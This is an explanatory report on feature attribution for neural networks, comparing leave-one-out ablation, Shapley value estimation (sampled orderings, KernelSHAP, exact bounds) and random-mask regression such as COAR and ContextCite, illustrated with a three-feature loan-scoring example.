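# Whether feature contributions averaged over random contexts show what a neural network relies on

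## What is being estimated, and what it means for a network to rely on a feature

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, often millions or more. Training adjusts the parameters on examples until the outputs are good enough, and then the parameters stay fixed. The network turns each input, such as a photograph, a loan application or a page of text, into an output. In this report, the output is usually a single number, such as a score for whether an applicant will repay a loan. Anyone with access to the network can read every parameter, but they will learn almost nothing about why a particular applicant got a low score.

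Feature attribution is one response to that problem. An attribution method takes a trained network and one input, and scores each feature of the input for its contribution to the output. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) uses the loan case as an example, where the attributions should show how much each feature influenced the decision on a specific applicant. A feature is whatever receives a score. It can be an input variable, a patch of an image, or a word or passage of a prompt. It can also be a component of the network itself, such as a convolutional filter (a small pattern detector in an image network) or an attention head (a unit that moves information between words in a language model).

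### Ablation, context and marginal effect

The obvious way to find out what a feature does is to remove it and run the network again. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 existing methods based on this idea. But a network built to receive ten numbers can't run on nine, so researchers instead ablate the feature, which means overriding it so that its original value no longer reaches the rest of the computation. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, do the same to components, for instance by setting all the weights of a filter to zero. A replacement rule determines what takes the place of the original value. Common choices are zero, an average, or a random draw from the data.

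The value function v(S) is the network's output when only the features in the set S keep their original values and the replacement rule fills in the rest. It is computed by running the full network on a partly overwritten input, but it is meant to represent the prediction when only the features in S are observed, which is how *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes it.

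Now add one feature, i, to a set S that lacks it. The set S is the context, and the change in output is the marginal effect of i in that context:

marginal effect of i in S = v(S with i) − v(S).

The leave-one-out effect, where the context is all the other features, is the marginal effect that takes the least compute to measure, with one extra run of the network per feature. But it uses only one of the 2^(n−1) possible contexts that each feature has in a network with n features. The smallest image network that Shah and colleagues studied has 2,306 filters, so the number of contexts for each filter is almost 700 digits long. That is too many to run, so methods that go beyond the leave-one-out effect average the marginal effect over randomly drawn contexts.

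### Why one removal is not enough

An invented example with three features shows what the extra contexts are for. Suppose a network scores loan applications. Feature A is the applicant's salary as the applicant reports it, B is the same salary as the employer reports it, and C is the presence of a guarantor. For one applicant the value function looks like this:

| Features left present | Output v |
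|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 6 |
| B | 6 |
| C | 2 |
| A, B | 6 |
| A, C | 5 |
| B, C | 5 |
| A, B, C | 5 |

A and B duplicate each other: either one takes the score from 0 to 6, and the other then adds nothing. C interacts with both. With no salary on file a guarantor raises the score by 2. Beside either salary figure it lowers the score by 1 (perhaps, in the training data, people with a decent salary who still needed a guarantor repaid less often). Subtracting rows gives every marginal effect:

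| Feature | Added to nothing | Added to one other feature | Added to both others (leave-one-out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 beside B, 3 beside C | 0 |
| B | 6 | 0 beside A, 3 beside C | 0 |
| C | 2 | −1 beside A, −1 beside B | −1 |

Ablating both salary figures together drops the score from 5 to 2, so the network does rely on salary. But the leave-one-out effects are 0 for each salary figure and −1 for the guarantor, C, which on their own would suggest that only the guarantor affects the score, and that it lowers it. Adding each feature alone to an empty application gives effects of 6, 6 and 2. These show that salary matters, but not that the two salary figures are redundant, and the effect for C is positive even though C lowers the score of the full application.

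Philosophers of causation know the problem with A and B well. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle still breaks if either rock is taken away, so testing one cause at a time makes it seem that neither rock mattered. In a variant, Suzy's rock arrives first, but Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers had missed. Removing Suzy's rock therefore makes Billy's the cause. Mueller argues that ablation studies of neural networks have both problems.

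The variant with a backup has a much-studied counterpart in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives a drink to someone, the model has to supply "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that three attention heads are largely responsible for writing that name to the output. Ablating all three changes the model's margin for the right name over the wrong one by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Gong and colleagues also prove that no score computed from single ablations, activations and gradients in the intact model is guaranteed to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from a component that does nothing.

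The gap can be far larger. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained ten small transformers (the architecture behind most language models) to sort lists of numbers, and studied components that score high on gradient-based importance but low on single ablation. Ablating these components one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8. In one of the ten networks, the single ablations very slightly improved accuracy, but the joint ablation reduced it from 73% to zero. Ye picked these components partly because their single effects were small, so the ratio is weak evidence about components in general, but it does show that leave-one-out effects can be a very poor guide to the effect of removing a group.

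Most redundancy is probably milder than this. In 2024 Mueller knew of no case in a large language model where several components were each fully sufficient at the same time, and thought that parallel causes in networks usually add up, which leaves each with some measurable effect. *TempShap* (2026), a paper on forecasting models, reports an intermediate case. Its test data contain two equally noisy copies of one signal, and the leave-one-out effects of the two copies sum to about half of the pair's joint contribution. When the planted correlation falls to 0.20, the shortfall disappears.

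The effects of ablating features one at a time can also add up to more than the effect of ablating them together. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) describes ablations of eight groups of three features in a network trained on gene-activity data. The joint effect was smaller than the sum of the single effects in 94.1% of the 5,000 downstream responses measured, and in most groups, ablating the third feature changed almost nothing once the other two were gone. The paper calls this redundancy, though it is nearly the reverse of A and B, whose single effects are zero and whose joint effect is large. The paper's pattern would also appear if the features in a group depended on each other in sequence, so that removing any one disabled them all.

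C has counterparts in real networks too. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons account for more than half of the effect, and many later neurons oppose them. One of these later neurons in Gemma 2 contributes −2.1 to the correct verdict in the intact model. Its contribution rose through zero to +3.9 as the experimenters weakened and then reversed the signal from the main neurons. (They measured contributions by swapping in values from a matched statement of the opposite truth value, and their strongest settings go outside the range of natural activations.) Ahmad and colleagues argue that such neurons are not dormant backups, because their opposition is already present in the intact model and ablation releases it. They find the same pattern in seven heads of the GPT-2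 circuit. If they are right, the leave-one-out effect of such a component is negative, like C's, whereas a dormant backup's would be zero. On either account, the component's marginal effect depends on what else is present.

### Three meanings of "relies on"

Whether the leave-one-out score of zero for A is a mistake depends on what someone wants to know, because people use "the network relies on this feature" to mean at least three different things.

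In one sense, a network relies on a feature for a particular real input if removing that feature and leaving everything else alone would change the output. The leave-one-out effect measures this. For the applicant in the table, the effect of A is correctly 0, at least under the chosen replacement rule. Someone deciding which form fields to drop may want this measure. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) likewise accepts leave-one-out measures, which treat shared signal as redundant, for selecting features, but considers them misleading for attributing predictive signal to features.

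A network can also be said to rely on a feature if the feature affects its outputs across the inputs that actually occur. Merrick, in *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance*, replaces one feature at a time with a random value from the dataset and averages the resulting change in the network's error over many inputs and replacements. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) measures reliance on shape, texture and colour by suppressing each in turn and recording the change in classification performance. By this standard A may well matter, because some employers never answer the letter, and for their employees the network has only the applicant's own figure. Averaging over inputs differs from averaging over contexts, though. If both salary figures were on file for every applicant and always agreed, Merrick's procedure would still replace only one at a time, leaving the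 other in place.

Under the remaining meaning, a good set of scores predicts what further ablations will do. Shah and colleagues fit one number per component so that the sum of the numbers for the components left in place, plus a constant, approximates the output. They test the result on random ablations not used in the fitting. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same criterion to language models, fitting its scores to predict the effects of randomly ablating the sources a response might depend on. The leave-one-out scores of the loan example fail this test. They predict that ablating both salary figures leaves the output at 5, but it falls to 2. No other three numbers would be exact either, because additive scores can be exact only if A has the same effect in every context, and A's effects range from 0 to 6. Any set of scores can therefore only approximate the effects,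 and how well it does so depends on which ablations it has to predict.

So an estimate can be right in one sense and wrong in another. A's four marginal effects are 6, 3, 0 and 0, so any average that gives weight to contexts without B is positive. That average reasonably describes partly ablated applications, but it is wrong about what happens if this applicant's salary figure is removed. C's effects are +2 once and −1 three times, so some weights make them cancel to zero even though C changes the output in every context.

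In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) quote a study of clinical trials in which researchers took near-zero scores to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result. They prove that this inference is not valid in general for a class of methods that includes some of the most widely used. For reasonably flexible networks, there are endless pairs that have identical scores at an input but behave arbitrarily differently around it. They advise defining the question first and then, where possible, answering it by querying the network directly.

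All three meanings are about a given trained network. Whether a feature carries information about the world is a separate question, and *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) shows that the answers can easily differ. It gives conditions under which "the function ignores this feature" and "this feature adds no information beyond the others" coincide, mainly that the features fix the outcome exactly and that no feature is determined by the rest. A and B violate the second condition. The applicant's figure adds no information once the employer's figure is known, but a network can still use both.

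### Which contexts, and what the outputs mean

Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Much of the disagreement comes from choices that users rarely see. For averages over random contexts, the two that matter most are which contexts to include, and with what weights, and the replacement rule, which determines what v(S) is and whether it is meaningful. Covert and colleagues treat how features are removed and how their effects are summarised as independent choices that can be combined freely, so a good choice of one does not correct a bad choice of the other.

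The scores in the loan table depend strongly on the context. The same eight outputs give scores of 0, 0 and −1 when measured from the full application, and 6, 6 and 2 when measured from the empty one.

Sundararajan and Najmi show how the replacement rule can change the scores. They trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes from ten measurements. Training left seven of the ten with a coefficient of zero, so the model provably does not use them. They then applied the same averaging formula, the Shapley value, to two value functions. When a fixed reference value replaced each absent feature, all seven unused measurements correctly scored zero. When v(S) was the model's average output over patients who resembled the patient being explained on the features in S, the unused measurements received non-zero scores because they correlate with measurements the model does use.

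Only the last of the eight rows in the loan table is an output on a real application. With twenty features there would be over a million rows, still with only one real input. For a neural network, this raises the further worry that many of the other inputs may be off-distribution, unlike anything in its training data. Shah and colleagues make the same point about components, noting that zeroing a filter does not remove it and shifts the network's internal activations away from their usual range.

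Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects that replacing a component's value can have on the output. Replacement deletes information, which is the effect people want to measure. The new value can also "spoof" the rest of the network, by making it process the input as if it were a different one or by putting it in a state that never arose in training. On the same name-completion task in GPT-2 small, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage to each component's function. For the median component, this damage was 11.1% of the damage from replacement with zero, and they argue that all of the additional damage from zero replacement is spoofing. Averaging over more random contexts makes the estimate more precise, but every term in the average still includes the damage from spoofing.

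## Sampling contexts in a trained network: Shapley values and random ablation

Two families of methods average a feature's marginal effect over random contexts without changing the trained network. One estimates the Shapley value from game theory. The other, sampled ablation, overrides random subsets of features and fits a linear model to the outputs. If both use the same value function, the averages they estimate differ only in how much weight they give contexts of each size.

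### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members, given what every subgroup would have earned alone. In attribution, the features take the place of the members and v(S) takes the place of the earnings. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = sum, over all contexts S that lack i, of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

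Here |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the weight given to the marginal effect in the second. A context can have any size from 0 to n − 1, and each of these n sizes gets a total weight of 1/n, shared equally among the contexts of that size. So one can average the marginal effects within each size, then take an unweighted average of the results over the sizes.

In the loan example, the marginal effect of feature A (the salary as the applicant reports it) is 6 in the empty context, 1.5 on average in the two contexts of size one, and 0 in the context of size two. Its Shapley value is (6 + 1.5 + 0)/3 = 2.5, and B's is the same. For C, the guarantor, the three averages are 2, −1 and −1, so its Shapley value is 0. The three Shapley values sum to 5, which is the score of the full application minus the score of the empty one.

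They always sum this way. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, list four properties that together single out the Shapley value:

- The scores sum to v(all features) − v(no features).
- Two features with equal marginal effects in every context get equal scores.
- A feature whose marginal effect is zero in every context scores zero.
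- If one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

The third property doesn't work in reverse, as C's score of zero shows.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko use the expression "1 OR 1" to show why they wanted a method that could handle redundancy. Hiding either value leaves the result at 1, so ablating one value at a time gives both a score of zero, as with the two salary figures. If a hidden value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected result with both hidden is 3/4. The Shapley value splits the remaining 1/4 equally, giving 1/8 to each.

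### Sampling orderings

The formula has 2^(n−1) terms for each feature, so beyond about twenty features people usually estimate the Shapley value. The standard method uses an equivalent definition, in which features are added one at a time, in random order, to an empty input. The features added before i are its context. Feature i is equally likely to land in any position, so every context size is equally likely, and all contexts of the same size are equally likely. The average marginal effect of i over all n! orders is therefore its Shapley value.

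Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009), in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*, turned this into an estimator. Saavedra-Nieves (2022), in *Sampling techniques for the approximation of solutions for TU games*, sets out the procedure, which for a neural network amounts to this:

1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Start with every feature ablated and restore them in that order, running the network after each one.
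3. Record the change in output at each step as the marginal effect of the feature just restored.
4. Repeat for m random orders, and average the m effects of each feature.

The loan example has only six orders. A comes first in two of them, with an effect of 6 each time. In one order it comes second, after C, and has an effect of 3. In the other three it comes after B and adds nothing. These six effects average 2.5, with a standard deviation of about 2.7. The estimate from m random orders therefore has a standard error of about 2.7/√m, which is 0.27 for 100 orders and 0.027 for 10,000, so each extra decimal place requires a hundred times as many orders.

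Going through one order of n features takes n − 1 runs of the network if the outputs for the full and empty inputs are already stored. With 20 features and 1,000 orders, explaining one prediction takes 19,000 runs. For the 2,306 filters of the small image network that Shah and colleagues studied, 1,000 orders would take 2.3 million runs.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko define v(S) as the average output when the features outside S take random values, so computing even one v(S) exactly would need many runs of the model. Their algorithm samples this average too. Each sample draws one random order and one random instance, fills the absent features with that instance's values, and runs the model twice, with and without the original value of i. The average difference between the two runs still converges on the Shapley value, but its variance now comes from both the choice of context and the choice of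 replacement values.

They also worked out how many samples this takes. If the output is a probability, a single sample lies between −1 and 1, so its variance is at most 1. In that worst case, about 65,000 samples per feature keep the error below 0.01 with 99% confidence, however many features there are. This assumes the average is roughly normally distributed; a bound in Saavedra-Nieves's slides that doesn't need the assumption gives about 106,000. Across 23 data sets and eight kinds of model, the largest variance they measured was 0.44, and most of the highest variances came from neural networks. On synthetic data, where they could compute the exact values, 1,000 samples per feature gave reasonably low errors and 10,000 gave scores very close to exact.

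Models that had learned almost nothing needed the fewest samples. A few samples were enough to explain one classifier that was right 32% of the time on data where always guessing the most common class would have been right 33% of the time. When the output hardly changes, the average settles quickly. A small standard error therefore doesn't show that an explanation is informative, only that the estimate is probably close to the average over all contexts.

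Their later paper, *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (2014), chooses samples more carefully. It replaces ordinary random numbers with a quasi-random sequence, which covers the space of orders and instances more evenly. The method also keeps a running estimate of each feature's variance and gives the next sample to the feature whose expected error would fall the most.

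### KernelSHAP: the same average from a regression

When the algorithm walks through an order, each run of the network informs the scores of at most two features, the one just restored and the one that comes next. A regression can use every run for every feature. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, KernelSHAP. (SHAP stands for Shapley additive explanations, and people now use the name for Shapley values of model predictions in general.)

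KernelSHAP fits a constant plus one number per feature, β(i), so that the constant plus the numbers of the features in S comes close to v(S). It chooses the numbers that minimise the weighted sum of squared errors, where the set S has weight

μ(S) = (n − 1) / [ (number of sets of size |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

If the regression uses these weights and includes every set, the fitted numbers are exactly the Shapley values. For the empty set and the full set, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the fit must match the outputs for those two sets exactly.

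In the loan example, this means that the constant is 0 and the three scores sum to 5. The other six sets each have weight 1/3. The fitted output for A and B together is 5 minus C's score, so matching the true output of 6 would require a score of −1 for C. Matching the true output of 2 for C alone would require a score of 2. The two sets have equal weight, so the best compromise between these scores is their midpoint, 0.5. In the same way, the outputs would require scores of 6 and 0 for A, with a midpoint of 3, and likewise for B. The three midpoints sum to 6.5, which is 1.5 too high, and subtracting 0.5 from each gives 2.5 for A, 2.5 for B and 0 for C.

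The fit describes the network poorly. It predicts 2.5 for A alone, where the true output is 6, and 2.5 for A with C, where the true output is 5. These errors come entirely from interactions between the features. The regression used all eight outputs, so there is no sampling error.

The weights in the regression determine which average it produces. Covert and Lee (2020) point out in *Improving KernelSHAP* that other weightings of the same regression also produce recognisable coefficients, but these are not Shapley values.

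In practice nobody runs every set, which weakens the guarantee that the regression returns Shapley values. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) notes that the usual derivation shows this only for the case where all 2^n sets are present. Lundberg and Lee's evidence that far fewer sets can suffice comes from simulation. In a survey that Sarpong and Commey summarise, Chen and colleagues say that sampling orderings is unbiased and that weighted regression needs fewer samples when the value function is well behaved.

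Much recent work is about which sets of features to sample. With n features, the original KernelSHAP draws sets of size s with probability proportional to 1/(s(n − s)), which favours very small and very large sets. Leverage-score sampling, a newer variant, draws every size equally often. *Adalina* (2026) derives a rule between these two that is optimal for its own estimator, with probabilities proportional to the square root of KernelSHAP's. With 20 features, KernelSHAP draws sets of size 1 about 5.3 times as often as sets of size 10, and *Adalina*'s rule draws them 2.3 times as often. All three converge to the same Shapley value because the estimator corrects for how often each size is drawn, so the choice affects only the speed of convergence.

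Many implementations also run each sampled set together with its complement, the features it left out. This was known to help, and *PolySHAP* (2026) explains why. The paper adds interaction terms to the regression so that it can fit the network's nonlinear behavior, then computes the Shapley values from that fit. The paper proves that KernelSHAP with complementary pairs is equivalent to a regression that includes the interactions between pairs of features. In its experiments, the regression with interaction terms was more accurate than both KernelSHAP and sampled orderings.

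Another improvement is to avoid drawing the same set twice. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) does this and uses methods from survey statistics to estimate the remaining error, which reaches zero once every set has been sampled. The paper makes clear that this error is measured with the method of computing v(S) held fixed. If that method gives wrong or meaningless values, sampling every set does not correct them.

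### Exact bounds without sampling

Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, replace sampling with methods from neural network verification, a field that proves statements about all the inputs in a region, for instance that no small change to an image can alter its classification. Their algorithm starts with all of a feature's contexts in one group and computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on the feature's marginal effect across the group. If the limits are too far apart, the algorithm picks another feature and splits the group into contexts that contain it and contexts that don't. It then computes limits for each half and keeps splitting where needed.

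The loan example shows why this can be much faster than enumeration. Suppose we split feature A's contexts by whether they contain B. When B is present, the marginal effect of A is always 0, so those contexts, which carry half of the total Shapley weight, need no more work. When B is absent, the effect is 6 or 3, so after one split, with the tightest possible limits, the Shapley value must lie between 1.5 and 3. Another split gives exactly 2.5. In a network with many features, one group might contain millions of contexts.

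Boetius and colleagues tested the algorithm mostly on networks trained on tables of data, with up to 60 columns. Plain enumeration was faster up to about 20 features, but beyond that it exhausted the 48 GB of memory on their graphics card. *Verified SHAP* computed exact values for up to 25 features, where the median time was 316 seconds. For a network with 60 features, it took 13 seconds to fix every score to within 10% of the network's output. But the difficulty doesn't depend only on the number of features, and the algorithm found no tight bounds on three data sets with fewer than 60. The kind of network also affects the running time. On one 22-feature data set, the exact values took 25 seconds for a network with piecewise-linear units and 670 seconds for one with smooth tanh units.

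The most striking case is a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits. Boetius and colleagues divided each image into an 8×8 grid, which gives 64 features and more than 10^19 sets, and their algorithm found the exact scores for one image in 34 seconds. This was feasible because the output was constant across large groups of sets. The researchers replaced absent patches with zero, and digit images are mostly black, so removing many of the patches probably made no difference. A photograph would be harder, and networks of this size are still much smaller than an image classifier with 2,306 filters, let alone a language model.

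Exact values also allow a check of the estimators. Within the available memory, neither KernelSHAP nor a newer tree-based estimator matched the accuracy of *Verified SHAP* on the three largest exactly solved problems. A single run of either estimator was much faster, but gave no indication of its variance. Running KernelSHAP 100 times to measure its variance took longer than the exact computation on two of the three problems. Leverage-score sampling beat KernelSHAP, as it had on smaller problems. The tree-based estimator had done well at explaining tree models, but its accuracy on neural networks varied widely between data sets.

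Computing Shapley values exactly removes sampling error, but the scores still depend on the replacement rule. The scores for the digit describe how the network responds to images with patches set to zero. An exact algorithm would also have given non-zero scores to the measurements that Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes model doesn't use.

### Random masks and the keep rate

Sampled ablation starts from a simpler procedure, which keeps each feature independently with the same probability p, called the keep rate. A mask lists the results, with a 1 for each feature kept and a 0 for each removed. After the network has run on the input under many random masks, an ordinary linear regression is fitted to predict the output from the mask. Each feature's score is its coefficient in that regression.

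With unlimited masks, these coefficients have an exact meaning. The entries of the mask are independent, so the regression treats each feature separately, and the coefficient of i is the covariance between its entry and the output, divided by the variance of the entry. For an entry that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, that ratio works out as

β(i) = (average output when i is present) − (average output when i is absent)

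Which other features are present doesn't depend on whether i is present, so both averages are taken over the same mixture of contexts. Their difference is therefore the average marginal effect of i over contexts in which each other feature is present with probability p.

The coefficient is still an average marginal effect, no matter how non-linear the network is or how badly the linear model fits it.

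For C in the loan example, the context is empty with probability (1 − p)², and the marginal effect is then 2. In every other context it is −1. The average is

2(1 − p)² − [1 − (1 − p)²] = 3(1 − p)² − 1

A has an effect of 6 when no other feature is present, 3 when only C is present, and 0 whenever B is present. The first context has probability (1 − p)² and the second has probability p(1 − p), so A's score is 6(1 − p)² + 3p(1 − p). The table compares this score at three keep rates with the Shapley value and the leave-one-out effect.

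| Average | Weight on contexts of size 0, 1, 2 | A and B (each) | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep rate 0.1 | 0.81, 0.18, 0.01 | 5.13 | 1.43 |
| Keep rate 0.5 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 2.25 | −0.25 |
| Keep rate 0.9 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.81 | 0.33 | −0.97 |
| Shapley value | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | −1 |

All five rows come from the same eight outputs, and C even changes sign. None of the differences is sampling error.

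The second column of the table is all that distinguishes them. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, give the general formula for a semivalue:

score(i) = sum over k from 0 to n − 1 of w(k) × (average marginal effect of i over contexts of size k)

The weights w(k) are non-negative and sum to 1. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the formula as a sampling procedure that draws a size k with probability w(k), then draws a context of that size at random. Setting every w(k) to 1/n gives the Shapley value, and putting all the weight on size n − 1 gives the leave-one-out effect. A keep rate of p gives binomial weights, where w(k) is the probability of getting k heads in n − 1 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. With p = 0.5, every context is equally likely, and game theorists call the result the Banzhaf value.

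A feature's Shapley value is also the unweighted average of its keep-rate scores over all values of p from 0 to 1. Averaging C's score, 3(1 − p)² − 1, gives its Shapley value of 0, and averaging A's gives 2.5. The Shapley value is the only semivalue whose scores always sum to v(all) − v(none). In the loan example that difference is 5, but the three keep-rate scores sum to 4.25 at a keep rate of 0.5 and to 11.69 at 0.1.

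With three features, every method gives some weight to most context sizes, but with many features the methods hardly overlap. For example, with 1,001 features and a keep rate of 0.9, about 95% of the contexts in random ablation contain between 881 and 919 of the other 1,000 features. The Shapley value gives those sizes only about 4% of its weight, and most of the rest goes to contexts with far more features missing. Switching from one method to the other therefore changes the question being answered, even if the code and the replacement rule stay the same.

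Masks with a high keep rate stay closer to the intact network, but they give the regression fewer examples of each feature being absent. At a keep rate of 0.95, each feature is absent from only about one mask in twenty. If the errors of the linear fit were equally large at both rates, it would take about 5.3 times as many masks to reach the same precision as at 0.5. In practice the errors are often smaller when fewer features are missing, which reduces the number of extra masks needed.

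### COAR: scoring the parts of a network

In 2024, Shah and colleagues applied sampled ablation to the components inside networks, in a method called COAR (component attribution via regression). They fit a regression that predicts the network's margin on one image from the mask. The margin is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. They tried the method on three image classifiers, one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and two on the much larger ImageNet.

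| Network | Components | Share ablated in each mask | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 convolutional filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 convolutional filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16 (a transformer) | 82,944 rows of weight matrices | 5% | 200,000 |

These are keep rates of 0.90 and 0.95, but in Shah and colleagues' setup every mask ablates exactly the same number of components. If every mask keeps exactly K components, adding 1 to every score and subtracting K from the constant leaves every prediction unchanged. The data therefore determine only the differences between scores, not their overall level.

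Suppose each mask in the loan example keeps exactly two features. The outputs are 6 for A and B, 5 for A and C, and 5 for B and C. A constant of 4 with scores of 1, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fits these outputs perfectly, but so does a constant of 6 with scores of 0, 0 and −1. The guarantor, C, has no effect in the first solution and lowers the output in the second. In both solutions, A scores 1 more than C, because replacing C with A alongside B raises the output from 5 to 6. In general, with unlimited masks of one fixed size, the difference between two features' scores equals the average change in output from swapping one for the other.

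This doesn't affect the rankings, but the zero point is arbitrary unless the software sets it by another rule. For example, a solver that selects the smallest scores will centre them on zero, so a positive score only means that a component contributes more than the average one. Someone who needs to know whether a component helps or harms can vary the number of ablated components, or add the intact network to the regression as a constraint.

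Shah and colleagues tested COAR on fresh random masks by measuring the correlation between the predicted and true margins. Adding a constant to every score wouldn't change this correlation, because all the masks in one comparison have the same size. For the ResNet-50, with 5% of filters ablated, COAR's average correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.34 for leave-one-out scores, the best alternative. For the ResNet-18, COAR's correlation was 0.74 with 10% ablated, the fraction used in fitting, and fell only to 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%.

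They also tried three gradient-based baselines that take less compute. One multiplies each component's gradient by the change in its parameters to approximate the leave-one-out effect without any ablation. The other two adapt neuron conductance and internal influence, which build on a gradient method for scoring inputs. Both had low correlations on all three networks. COAR beat every baseline at every ablation fraction tested, and still did so with two to five times fewer masks.

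The leave-one-out scores in this comparison have no sampling error, since each is the exact effect of one ablation. They did worse because they measure a filter's effect when all the others are working, which poorly predicts its effect when a thousand others are missing. The test suits COAR, because it uses the same kind of random ablation used to fit COAR. If the task were to predict the effect of ablating one filter in the intact network, leave-one-out would be right by definition.

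Some of COAR's shortfall from a perfect correlation must be sampling error, because the ResNet-18 had about 22 masks per coefficient, the ResNet-50 about 4, and the transformer only 2.4. By a rough, standard approximation for least-squares regression, unlimited masks would have raised the ResNet-50's correlation from 0.65 to about 0.73, but the ResNet-18's only from 0.74 to about 0.75. The rest of the gap, which more masks would not reduce, comes from interactions between filters. For the ResNet-18, these interactions would account for over 40% of the variation in the margin.

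Shah and colleagues acknowledged the mismatch between a linear model and a network full of interactions, and tested experimentally how well the model fit. Their goal was to predict the full change in output that ablation causes, including any distortion that arises because ablating a component is not the same as removing it. Distortion from zeroing filters therefore can't make a COAR score wrong, but it can make the score less relevant to someone who wants to know what a filter does in normal operation.

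### ContextCite: scoring the passages of a prompt

Language models often answer questions from documents that the user supplies, and it is useful to know which sentences an answer came from. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses sampled ablation to find them. The features are usually the sentences of the supplied text. The method deletes a random half or so of the sentences, computes the probability that the model would still have produced the same answer, and repeats this with new random selections. Deleting sentences avoids the need to choose a replacement value, but the remaining text may no longer be coherent.

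Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, which makes them awkward for a linear model, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the answer, instead of the probabilities themselves. They also use the lasso, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many to exactly zero.

The lasso lets ContextCite use few ablated prompts. In the paper's main illustration, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and ContextCite scores all 98 from only 32 ablated prompts. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 coefficients from 32 outputs, but the lasso often can if most of the true coefficients are close to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this on summarisation and question answering, and found that even in long texts, only a small number of sentences changed the probability of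 a statement by a factor of two or more when removed. In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for nearly all of the effect, and removing both changed the log-odds by about the sum of the changes from removing each alone.

If an answer draws a little on each of fifty sentences, the sparsity assumption fails, and with few ablations the lasso may assign nonzero scores to only a handful of them. The penalty also shrinks those nonzero scores, so they no longer exactly equal average marginal effects. Using more ablated prompts with a weaker penalty would reduce both problems.

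ContextCite draws every subset of sentences with equal probability, so it keeps each sentence with probability 0.5. This handles redundant sentences better than leave-one-out does. If two sentences state the same fact and either is enough for the answer, leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, as it does for the two salary figures. Random ablation removes the other copy half the time, so with enough ablations and little shrinkage, each sentence scores about half of the fact's full effect. But almost all the evidence comes from heavily cut texts. With 98 sentences, fewer than one draw in 100,000 would keep more than 70 of the other 97. A sentence's score therefore mostly reflects how the model answers from half a document, which may differ from how it answers from the whole.

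### Getting by with fewer model calls

Even 32 extra runs per answer take a lot of compute if a service has to attribute millions of answers. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* introduces AT2, a method that runs ablations only during a single training stage, so attributing a new answer takes none. It uses attention weights, which set how much each attention head draws on each earlier word and which the model already computes as it writes. AT2 learns one coefficient per head so that the weighted sum of a passage's attention weights predicts the effects of random ablations across a set of training examples. Its scores were about as good as those from methods that run many ablations for each answer, which took several times as much compute.

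AT2 samples nothing when it scores a new answer, so it has no sampling error in the usual sense. Like any trained predictor, it can still be wrong, and its error depends on whether the new text resembles the training examples. Recomputing the attention weights would return the same scores whether or not they were accurate, so the only way to check them is to run new ablations.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, offer a proof, which neither method has. They estimate the leave-one-out effect of every token (a word or part of a word) in a prompt at once, using a number of model calls that doesn't grow with the prompt's length. They give each token a dial that runs from fully present to fully switched off, and study how the output changes as the dials turn. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, gives the first-order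 effects of all the dials together. Turning all the dials at once in random directions gives estimates of the higher-order effects. Their algorithm then identifies the few tokens for which these estimates are least reliable and measures their effects directly.

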